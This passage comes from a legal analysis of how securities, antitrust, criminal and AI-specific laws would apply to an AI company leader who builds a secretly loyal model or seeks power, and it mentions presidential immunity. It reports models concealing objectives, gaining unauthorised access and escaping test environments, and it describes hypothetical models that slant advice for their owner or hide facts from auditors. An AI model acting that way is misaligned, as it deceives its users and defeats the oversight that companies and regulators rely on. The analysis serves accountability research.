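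Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press put the base offering at 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company had set aside up to 20% for ordinary retail investors. The offer price limits what buyers can recover. If a falsehood in the prospectus came to light and the shares fell to $50, someone who had paid $83 could claim $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total if every original buyer still held their shares. Those buyers have nothing to claim while the shares trade above $83.

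Section 11 also covers only what was false when the registration statement took effect, so it would not cover a secret loyalty built into a model the following month. Buyers lose the right to sue three years after the offering, even if the company hid the truth.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) identifies it as a "controlled company", like SpaceX. According to KSL, Anthropic used the exemption that comes with this status to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating and governance committee.

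Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Some of those risks bear on seizing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

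Mills thinks this is unusually candid, but Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

Warnings like these partly protect a company, because investors can't easily claim surprise at something it told them about, but they can also create liability. Facebook warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that investors could sue, because presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility can mislead. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling still binds federal trial judges in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. A leader there who let the company warn that models *might* hide their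 objectives, while knowing that one was hiding its loyalty to him, would be taking a serious legal risk.

### Signing the accounts

Once a company is public, its chief executive and chief financial officer must sign two certifications for every quarterly and annual report. Congress required this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, in which senior executives had blamed their subordinates.

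In one certification, executives confirm that they know of no material falsehood in the company's report, that they have checked the company's systems for gathering information, and that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving management. False statements in this certification can lead to an SEC case.

The other provision carries criminal penalties. As reproduced in Justia's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), it requires the executives to certify that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs knowing that the certification is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the signature was also wilful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

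The enforcement record is less frightening than these numbers. The first chief executive charged under the provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said he had known nothing about the fraud, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all charges.

The criminal certification leaves a gap for coups because it concerns money. A company whose model secretly favours its leader might still have accurate accounts. The other certification covers more, but only what the signer knows. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research. If those models hid something from the people who prepare the company's reports, Dario Amodei could sign a false certification in good faith and commit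 no offence.

### Listed companies and private ones

A stock market listing changes what outsiders can find out more than it changes what is illegal. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the SEC. MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) pointed out that the company's account of its risks was confidential too. The public could not read it until 26 October. That month, loops was still working out from the charter who sat on the board and who had chosen them.

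A listed company must also report some events within four business days, including the departure of a chief executive. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over how the company is run, and an executive officer knows this, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. A worried director can therefore force a disclosure by resigning and explaining why. OpenAI's directors had no such procedure in November 2023, and the public spent months guessing what they meant when they accused Altman of not being candid.

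Private companies don't file these reports, and their executives don't sign the certifications. But Rule 10b-5 covers private sales of shares too. Elizabeth Holmes never took Theranos, her blood-testing company, public, but in 2022 a judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison for defrauding its investors. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether Altman had misled OpenAI's investors. Private investors have to prove that they personally relied on a lie, but they are usually rich and often negotiate rights to information that public shareholders don't get.

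A listing also ties leaders' wealth to a share price that can fall on any trading day. According to Lichtenberg, each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A scandal would reduce that value within minutes, long before a case reached a judge. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so the threat of such losses weakens as they give it away.

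Whether a stock market listing improves scrutiny of a company's AI depends partly on the company's other businesses. Google's models are one part of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so a fact that would be material to investors in a pure AI company might be too small to matter to Alphabet's. The same problem applies to xAI inside SpaceX, though less strongly, because so much of SpaceX's valuation rests on AI.

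### A worked example

Suppose the chief executive of a listed AI company has two engineers train the company's main model to slant its advice whenever a question involves the chief executive's interests. The chief executive also signs an annual report stating that the company tests its models for hidden objectives and that the models serve only the user.

The statement is false, and the chief executive made it by signing the report. If the report had contained nothing on the subject, a claim would be much weaker after the Macquarie decision. A vague promise to take trust seriously probably wouldn't be enough to support a claim, because judges tend to treat such language as harmless sales talk.

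Materiality looks fairly easy to prove. Banks, hospitals and governments would surely cancel contracts if they learned that the model was working for someone else, and investors would want to know about that.

The chief executive also had the necessary intent, but proving it is difficult. The complaint must give specific facts that make guilt at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. As in a derivative suit, investors need those facts before they can demand documents, so realistically one of the engineers has to talk. The SEC is better placed because it can subpoena records before it sues, and it pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

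Reliance is no obstacle, since the shares trade widely and judges would presume it.

Private claims require a loss, which leads to strange results. While the scheme stays secret, the share price doesn't fall and nobody has a private claim. Once a newspaper exposes the scheme and the price drops, people who bought shares between the company's report and the exposure can sue. People who already owned shares and kept them can't, and neither can voters who own none. If the scheme succeeded and made the company the most powerful in the country, the share price might rise, and investors would have no loss to sue over.

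If the annual report had clearly stated that the model favours the chief executive, the chief executive would not have committed securities fraud, however dangerous the model was, because the offence requires deceiving investors. Anyone who bought shares after reading the report would have no claim under Rule 10b-5, though the duty of loyalty and other laws might still apply.

Disclosure offers little escape to a chief executive plotting a *secret* loyalty, because it would end the secrecy. The chief executive has to choose between lying to investors, which is a crime, and exposing the plan. That deters a chief executive who expects to be caught. Having to disclose deters far less when the leader isn't hiding anything. A company could openly reserve its strongest model for a small internal group, or sell armed systems that obey one official, and investors might welcome it.

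Even the duty to keep accurate books has an exception that favours presidents. Under a 1977 statute, someone who cooperates with a federal agency on a national security matter isn't liable for inaccurate records if the agency's head, using authority from the president, ordered the act in writing. The exception doesn't cover lies to investors, but a president working with a company leader could use it to reduce the evidence in the company's records.

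### Agreements between rivals

Antitrust law is about competition, whereas securities law is mostly about lies. Senator John Sherman, for whom the main US antitrust statute is named, told the Senate in 1890 that a people who would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the necessities of life. Judges today ask the much narrower question of whether a company's conduct harmed competition in a particular market.

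Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The worst kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal whatever their justification. An individual can get up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, which a judge can raise to twice the gain or loss from the crime. Prosecutors use these penalties mainly against cartels, and executives do go to prison for taking part. If two AI companies agreed that one would sell to banks and the other to the armed forces, the people who made the deal could be convicted.

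A joint plot by several company leaders is riskier than a plot by one. If the leading companies agreed to keep their best models for themselves and sell only weaker ones, that would look like an agreement to restrict output, and other companies could sue over it even if prosecutors did not bring a case.

The same rule makes it harder for rivals to agree to be careful. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to act together. A private pact among AI companies to slow down might be an illegal restraint of trade, even if its real purpose was safety. The companies would face much less legal risk if Congress required them to slow down. The president could also help under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, which gives companies an antitrust defence if they cooperate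 under an agreement the government has approved. That is reasonable in an emergency, but it gives the president a say in which AI companies may work together.

### Winning the race lawfully

A single company can violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act by monopolising a market. Under the standard test, which the Supreme Court gave in 1966, the company must have monopoly power and must have gained or kept it by excluding competitors rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. In 2004 the Court added that having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices are lawful in themselves, because the prospect of high profits encourages companies to innovate.

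An AI company could build a model a year ahead of its competitors, keep it to itself, and use it to design the next one, so that its lead grows to two years and then to four. If the company has no agreement with a rival and has done nothing to exclude one, Section 2 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply, because American companies, with rare exceptions, have no duty to sell to competitors. Yet this situation is very close to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

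There is a good case for leaving the company alone. Punishing it would discourage research, and judges are badly placed to decide which inventions are too good for one owner. Large monopolies have also tended to attract challengers eventually, but that argument is weaker for AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use its AI to improve its AI, and that Anthropic believes it would otherwise lose to rivals. If this works well, the leader may get further ahead over time, and waiting for a challenger could be a mistake.

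The company becomes vulnerable when it uses contracts to hold others back. Judges weigh an exclusive deal's effects on competition, and they worry most when it closes off a large share of a market, often 40% or more. Deals that might fail include:

- A dominant chipmaker promises most of its output to one AI company on condition that the company's rivals get none.
- A dominant AI company refuses to run on any cloud service that also hosts its competitors.
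- An AI company makes investors promise not to fund anyone else.

Musk accused OpenAI of something like the last of these in his lawsuit, and in March 2025 the judge refused to issue an early injunction because the evidence was too weak. An ordinary exclusive licence for one customer would almost certainly be lawful when many other models are on the market.

Monopolisation is a crime that carries the same maximum penalties as taking part in a cartel, but prosecutors had not used the criminal provision for more than 40 years until 2022, when they charged Nathan Zito, who ran a paving company in Montana. He had proposed that he and a competitor divide up highway repair work, and he pleaded guilty. That precedent poses little risk to an AI executive whose company became dominant through research.

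### Mergers and near-mergers

Companies can also gain dominance by buying other companies, and the authorities can act before the harm occurs. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Parties to larger deals (in 2026, generally those worth more than $133.9 million) must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, before completing the deal. If the government has concerns, it can demand far more documents and ask a judge to block the deal.

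AI companies have often made deals that resemble mergers but are harder for antitrust regulators to review. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. That December the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a smaller rival, and hired its founder. The merger notification rules also exempt mergers between two companies that the same person already controls, so a founder who owned an AI company and a defence company might be able to combine them without notifying regulators.

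### Antitrust action in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in return for shares of revenue, some rights to be consulted, and commitments that the AI companies would spend much of the money on their cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for AI companies to switch partners. The FTC did not sue over the partnerships then, but it continued a broad investigation of Microsoft that included AI and cloud services.

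A case about search engines went further. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Justice Department wanted him to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. In September, Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. His order limited how Google could distribute an AI product, but did not restrict its right to develop a better one. Both sides appealed.

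Private companies also sued. In August 2025, xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of illegally shutting out competitors by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's software. A Texas judge allowed the case to proceed that autumn.

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, decided in 2024 that it had no merger to review between Microsoft and OpenAI because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. In November 2025 it began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on the largest platforms. In December it opened a case against Meta for keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and another against Google over the use of publishers' content for AI. By February 2026 it had told Meta that it intended to order temporary measures while the WhatsApp case continued.

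The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which would be billions of dollars for Meta or Google. It cannot imprison anyone, though some member states imprison people for certain cartel offences. The agencies' actions in both places also concerned companies and their contracts, not executives' personal conduct.

### More witnesses, and few prisoners

Securities and antitrust law together constrain executives mainly by producing evidence. To deceive investors, an executive at a listed AI company has to mislead auditors, lawyers, underwriters and a finance chief who could also go to prison. Any of them might refuse to cooperate or keep copies of documents. An executive who wants to buy a rival has to give regulators documents explaining the reasons for the deal. A head of state faces no equivalent requirements. The US government's own bonds are exempt from Section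 11, the Sherman Act doesn't apply to the federal government, and no president has to certify the nation's accounts under threat of 20 years in prison.

Executives can learn to leave less evidence, though. In his 2024 ruling, Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how far Google had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. The company's staff chats were automatically deleted after a day unless someone saved them. The system also relies on many people who have access to the facts and reason to fear the consequences of lying. If AI systems that obeyed the chief executive drafted the filings, kept the books and searched the archives, the company could still file its reports on time, but far fewer people would be able to know if they were false.

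## Add criminal law and laws written for AI

Company, securities and antitrust law mostly protect people who might lose money, while criminal law also protects the government itself. For a coup, the main question is how early in the plot each crime begins.

These are the main federal crimes that the six test acts could involve. The prison terms are maximums for one count, and judges usually impose shorter sentences.

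| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | When it could first apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Two or more people agreed to obstruct a government function by deceit, and one of them took a step | 5 years | At the first step after the agreement |
| Seditious conspiracy | Two or more people agreed to overthrow the government or oppose its authority by force | 20 years | When they agree |
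| Computer intrusion | The defendant intentionally got into a computer without authority, or damaged one by sending it code | Usually 1 to 10 years for a first offence | At the first attempted break-in |
| Wire fraud | The defendant used phones or the internet in a scheme to get money or property by an important lie | 20 years | When the plotter tries to sell a rigged model |
| False statements | The defendant knowingly lied to the federal government about something important | 5 years | At the first lie to an official |
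| Obstruction | The defendant destroyed or falsified records to hinder a federal investigation | 20 years | When the plotter deletes evidence |
| Rebellion | The defendant incited, started, assisted or joined an uprising against federal authority | 10 years | When someone incites an uprising |
| Treason | Someone who owed the country allegiance made war on it or helped its enemies | Death | When forces assemble |

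### Crimes against the government

Treason has the harshest penalty, but the charge applies too late in a plot to be much use. In 1807, in a case about two associates of the former vice president Aaron Burr, the Supreme Court held that planning a war against the United States isn't treason until men have assembled for it. The Constitution also requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act for a conviction, and a plotter whose soldiers were machines might leave no such witnesses. A defence lawyer could also argue that machines aren't assembled men, though a judge would probably reject that.

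Rebellion is easier to prove and covers one person acting alone, but prosecutors almost never use the charge. They charged nobody with it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Prosecutors charged the leaders with seditious conspiracy instead. The U.S. Code's *Seditious conspiracy* (2021) covers two or more people who "conspire to overthrow, put down, or to destroy by force the Government", even if nobody carries out the plan. The maximum sentence is twice that for taking part in a rebellion. Stewart Rhodes, who led the Oath Keepers militia, never entered the Capitol, but in 2023 a judge sentenced him to 18 years, which President Trump later cut short.

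The requirement of force is a serious limit. In 2012 a judge acquitted members of the Hutaree, a Michigan militia, of this charge because their talk of fighting the police didn't amount to an agreement to fight the federal government. A plot that relied on slanted advice, blackmail or forged documents might involve no force until its last day, or none at all.

### Crimes on the way to power

A plotter who avoids violence still has to deceive people, so ordinary criminal laws are more useful here. If a chief executive sells a bank a model described as neutral that secretly favours the chief executive, that is probably wire fraud. It wouldn't matter that the bank got a good model at a fair price, because in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had done the work but lied to win the contract.

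Wire fraud covers only money and property, though. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that hiding information someone would want before making a decision isn't wire fraud by itself. An executive who gave the model away to sway voters might escape the charge, since a vote isn't property.

The law on computer intrusion is weak against insiders who misuse access they were given. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held that he hadn't committed intrusion, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a bad reason. A chief executive with permission to alter the company's model presumably has the same defence. An engineer who got in with a stolen password doesn't, and neither does anyone who uses a rigged model to plant harmful code in customers' computers.

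Computer intrusion is also a crime only if a person intended it. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems during a test and nobody meant it to, prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone.

Lying to the government is probably the easiest of these crimes to prove, because it requires no oath, victim or money. The crime covers statements to federal agencies and, in an investigation, to Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, advised AI developers to expect more inquiries from the new Congress, check how they keep documents, and make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

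An accusation against an executive may not lead to a criminal charge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren said Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had "demonstrably lied to Congress". The dispute was about chips that Nvidia had shipped to one customer. According to Newsweek, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

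Destroying records to hinder an investigation can be obstruction even if the investigation has not begun. A plotter who deletes training logs for this reason faces up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to five for lying to a regulator about what the logs contained.

### What an agreement adds

Most crimes require someone to do the harmful thing or come close to doing it. Conspiracy matters most here because it applies much earlier, once people have agreed on a crime and started to prepare. The agreement needn't be formal or written, as the law firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys explains in its account of seditious conspiracy.

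The most useful conspiracy charge for an AI plot is probably conspiracy to defraud the United States. Judges have long interpreted "defraud" to include obstructing the government's work by deceit, so prosecutors don't have to prove force or financial loss. Suppose two executives agree to sell the Defense Department a model that secretly obeys one of them, and the other executive emails a colleague to ask for a draft proposal. Both executives have committed a crime even though nobody has trained the model yet, but the colleague, who doesn't know about the plan, has not.

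Conspiracy law also helps prosecutors build their case, so every recruit makes a plot riskier for its leader. Prosecutors can usually use one member's messages about the plan as evidence against the others, and each member can be guilty of foreseeable crimes that the others commit to further the plan. Prosecutors can also offer the least guilty member a lighter sentence in return for testimony.

### One person and a great many AI systems

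The seditious conspiracy statute requires "two or more persons", so a leader who used AI systems in place of engineers, lawyers and guards might have nobody to conspire with. Federal law generally counts companies as persons, along with individuals, but has no such rule for software.

The nearest precedents also suggest that an AI system wouldn't count as a co-conspirator. In *United States v. Stevens* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a man couldn't conspire with a company he owned when he was the only person acting for it. Federal judges also generally hold that a suspect can't conspire with an undercover agent who is only pretending to agree. In both situations, judges look for two people who actually share a plan.

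A decent counterargument starts from the reason judges have given for punishing conspiracy separately, which is that groups are more dangerous than individuals because they can do more work and their members discourage one another from backing out. A million obedient copies of an AI system could do far more work than a group of humans, and none would back out. But judges are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so Congress would probably have to change the wording.

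Because of this gap, a lone plotter mainly escapes liability for planning. Under federal law, someone who deliberately causes another to commit a criminal act is guilty as if they had done it themselves, and a judge could easily treat an AI system as the plotter's tool. A person acting alone can also commit attempted wire fraud or attempted intrusion. But federal law has no general crime of attempt or preparation, so a leader who privately trained a model to obey them, and hadn't yet lied about it or sold it, might have committed no federal crime.

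In 2026, an executive plotting a crime at a leading AI company would probably still need a few knowing accomplices. Companies could keep it that way by requiring two people to approve any change to how they train a model. The executive would then have to recruit the second approver into a conspiracy or deceive them and leave a witness.

### The Park doctrine

Executives accused of a crime often reply that they knew nothing about it. In a few fields that isn't a defence.

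John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about it, and found more when they returned. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and hadn't done so. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the violation, but he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

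Lawyers call this the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*. Prosecutors mainly use it for misdemeanours under food and drug law, which carry at most a year in prison for a first offence. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack DeCoster and his son Peter to three months each after their company's eggs made thousands of people ill. Congress also mentions responsible officers in the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, but prosecutors using those laws generally have to prove negligence or knowledge.

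Nothing similar covers AI. If it did, a chief executive couldn't escape guilt by avoiding finding out about a model's secret loyalty. The usual objection, that people shouldn't go to prison for something they didn't know about, is stronger for AI than for warehouses. Any inspector can see rat droppings, but even a model's own developer may fail to notice a hidden objective. It would be fairer to require leaders to run specified tests and punish those who skip them than to punish anyone whose model turns out to have a hidden objective.

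### How many executives go to prison

The US government does not regularly publish a count of convicted executives. The best-known count comes from the Corporate Fraud Task Force, which President George W. Bush set up after Enron collapsed. In the task force's first five years, an unusually active period, the Justice Department counted 1,236 corporate fraud convictions, including those of 214 chief executives and company presidents.

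In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 settlements that federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of those cases, and most of the people they charged weren't senior.

Judging by more recent figures, prosecutors don't seem to have become tougher. TRAC, a research group then at Syracuse University, found that federal white-collar prosecutions roughly halved in the decade after 2011. The Justice Department's Fraud Section, which handles many of the largest cases, convicted about 250 people in 2024. A large share of its work concerns healthcare fraud, so many of those defendants were doctors or clinic owners. That year, the SEC obtained orders barring 124 people from serving as directors or officers of public companies.

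Famous founders sometimes go to prison. In 2024 a judge sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to 25 years for stealing customers' money. The same year Changpeng Zhao, founder of the rival exchange Binance, received a four-month sentence for failing to maintain controls against money laundering. Binance had agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

These figures probably understate the risk of conviction for a leader who plotted a coup. In a typical corporate case, employees far below the top break the law to increase the company's profits, and prosecutors can't show that the chief executive knew. A chief executive whose company trained a model to serve them would be the main beneficiary and probably the person who gave the order. Bankman-Fried's case was more like that, and three of his former colleagues testified against him. But the figures show that a large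 company's guilt seldom leads to the conviction of its top executives.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law written for the most advanced AI models. An AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to the state. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can ask a court to fine the developer up to $1 million per violation.

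New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups both laws with SB 315, a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026.

Neither California's nor New York's AI safety law makes officers personally liable for the company's failures or creates a new crime. The fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a LessWrong post, adds that the penalties are still untested in practice and that the companies write their own safety protocols.

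California's law is probably more useful for producing evidence. It protects safety employees who report certain dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so internally. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Without a rule like this, outsiders might never learn that a company had kept a powerful model for itself.

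### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act allows far larger fines, but they too fall on the company. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The AI Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person, so the Commission could fine an individual who offered a model in their own name. When a chief executive acts for a company, the company is the provider, so the fine wouldn't apply to the executive.

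The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law would be weakest during development, when someone would build a secret loyalty into an AI system.

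The AI Act is also weak on internal use. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company places a model on the European market. A preamble to the law suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may be exempt if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A leader who used a model to plan a takeover would surely affect people's rights, but the Commission would have to find out about it to enforce the duties.

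### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

**The FRONTIER Act.** Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced this bill in July. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity", so the ordinary duties fall on companies. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) put the penalty for breaking them at up to $1 million per violation per day. A single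 violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million.

The emergency powers in the July text came closer to personal liability. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The order would bind the company and anyone who knew of it and worked with the company to defy it. Violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The maximum sentence would be 10 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

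An executive who knowingly kept a suspended model running could therefore go to prison. But that liability would begin only after the government had discovered the danger and issued an order, so it would do nothing against a leader whose plot was still secret.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that independent organisations would check the models, and they mention no liability for named officers.

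Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the **SAFE AI Act**. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

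The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help people if an escaped agent hacked their systems, a case in which criminal law has no guilty human to punish. The provision would apply poorly to a model with a secret loyalty, because a model that quietly serves its maker is doing what its maker intended. Hashim and colleagues again describe liability for the developer and don't mention its officers.

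The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. It may also be the draft's most useful power against a lone plotter because it would keep more people in a position to notice a plot, though the sponsors meant it for a different danger. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim thinks is much too long.

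Other proposals also focus on fining companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order (Office of Congressman Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, 2026). A separate draft from June would double the maximum fine for wire fraud, and the law firm McGuireWoods warned in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that executives could face more legal risk when someone uses AI to commit fraud. This draft comes closer to personal liability, but it punishes fraud committed with AI and doesn't address who controls the AI.

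A law that imposes duties only on companies can still expose individuals to criminal liability. If federal law required AI developers to report on their models, an executive who knowingly lied in a report could face up to five years in prison for false statements, even if the reporting law fined only the company. A simple way for Congress to strengthen executives' accountability would be to make chief executives certify the reports themselves, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for company financial reports.

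### Secret loyalty and exclusive use

None of the laws in force expressly forbids building a secret loyalty into a model. California, New York and the EU could each punish a developer that lied about a secret loyalty or hid it from a required assessment, but only in some circumstances. The EU also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban might cover a chatbot that steered users towards its owner's interests, if the Commission or a national regulator could prove the harm. The maximum fine is 7% of turnover.

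The American laws and bills define danger more narrowly. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk means that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or violent crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. California's definition is similar. A model that helped one person take over a government gradually, with nobody hurt, would probably meet none of these conditions.

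The same text requires companies to report when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. If the chief executive ordered the deception, it is hard to say that the model deceived the developer. The provision on unauthorised changes to a model covers a rogue engineer quite well, but it has the same flaw because the chief executive can usually authorise the change.

Exclusive use is more clearly lawful. The AI laws, like antitrust law, don't require a company to release its best model, and some of their rules may discourage it. If the MONITOR Act's approval process applied only to release, a company could avoid it by keeping the model for its own staff. Advance testing under the SAFE AI Act would cover internal use too, and an emergency order under the July FRONTIER text could restrict use by particular people. But both would look for danger from the model, and a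 model can pass the safety tests while giving its few users enormous power.

The July FRONTIER text also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company leader couldn't use that exclusion on their own, but a president who had a legal basis for using the model could.

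## Set out a head of state's immunities and the checks that remain

Two executives who agree to sell the Defense Department a rigged AI model can go to prison for conspiracy even if they never finish the plan, but a president who plots with the attorney general to stay in power unlawfully might never face a trial. Federal prosecutors won't charge a sitting president, and even after the president leaves, judges can't examine some of what the president did in office.

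### Protection during the term

The Justice Department concluded in 1973, during the Watergate scandal, and again in 2000 that prosecuting a sitting president would violate the Constitution by crippling the executive branch. No court has ruled on the question, but federal prosecutors follow the department's opinion. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, the special counsel Jack Smith dropped both federal cases against him.

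This kind of delay can become permanent. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, including seditious conspiracy. A president who committed such a crime in the first year of two consecutive terms would leave office about seven years later, too late to be charged unless a judge decided that the five-year limit was paused during the presidency.

The department's opinion doesn't bind state prosecutors, though none has tried a sitting president. In May 2024, when Trump was out of office, a New York jury convicted him on 34 counts of falsifying business records. The judge sentenced him ten days before he returned to the White House and imposed no punishment.

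Presidents also have strong protection from lawsuits. Ernest Fitzgerald lost his Air Force job after telling Congress about cost overruns on a cargo plane, and he sued Richard Nixon for approving the reorganisation that removed him. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a president never has to pay damages for official acts, whatever his motive. Executives have weaker protection, because the business judgment rule stops shielding a chief executive once a shareholder proves disloyalty.

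A US president's immunity does not cover private conduct. In 1997 the Supreme Court let Paula Jones sue Bill Clinton during his presidency over something he allegedly did before taking office. Members of Congress and police officers have sued Trump over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that a president campaigning for re-election acts as a candidate, not an office-holder. Amit Mehta, the judge in the Google search case, has since let the main claims continue.

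### The 2024 immunity ruling

In August 2023 a grand jury indicted Trump for trying to overturn his 2020 election defeat. According to the indictment, he spread claims of fraud that he knew were false, arranged false slates of electors in seven states, and pressed the Justice Department to open sham investigations. He also urged Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes and exploited the violence at the Capitol. Trump argued that nobody could prosecute a former president for official acts.

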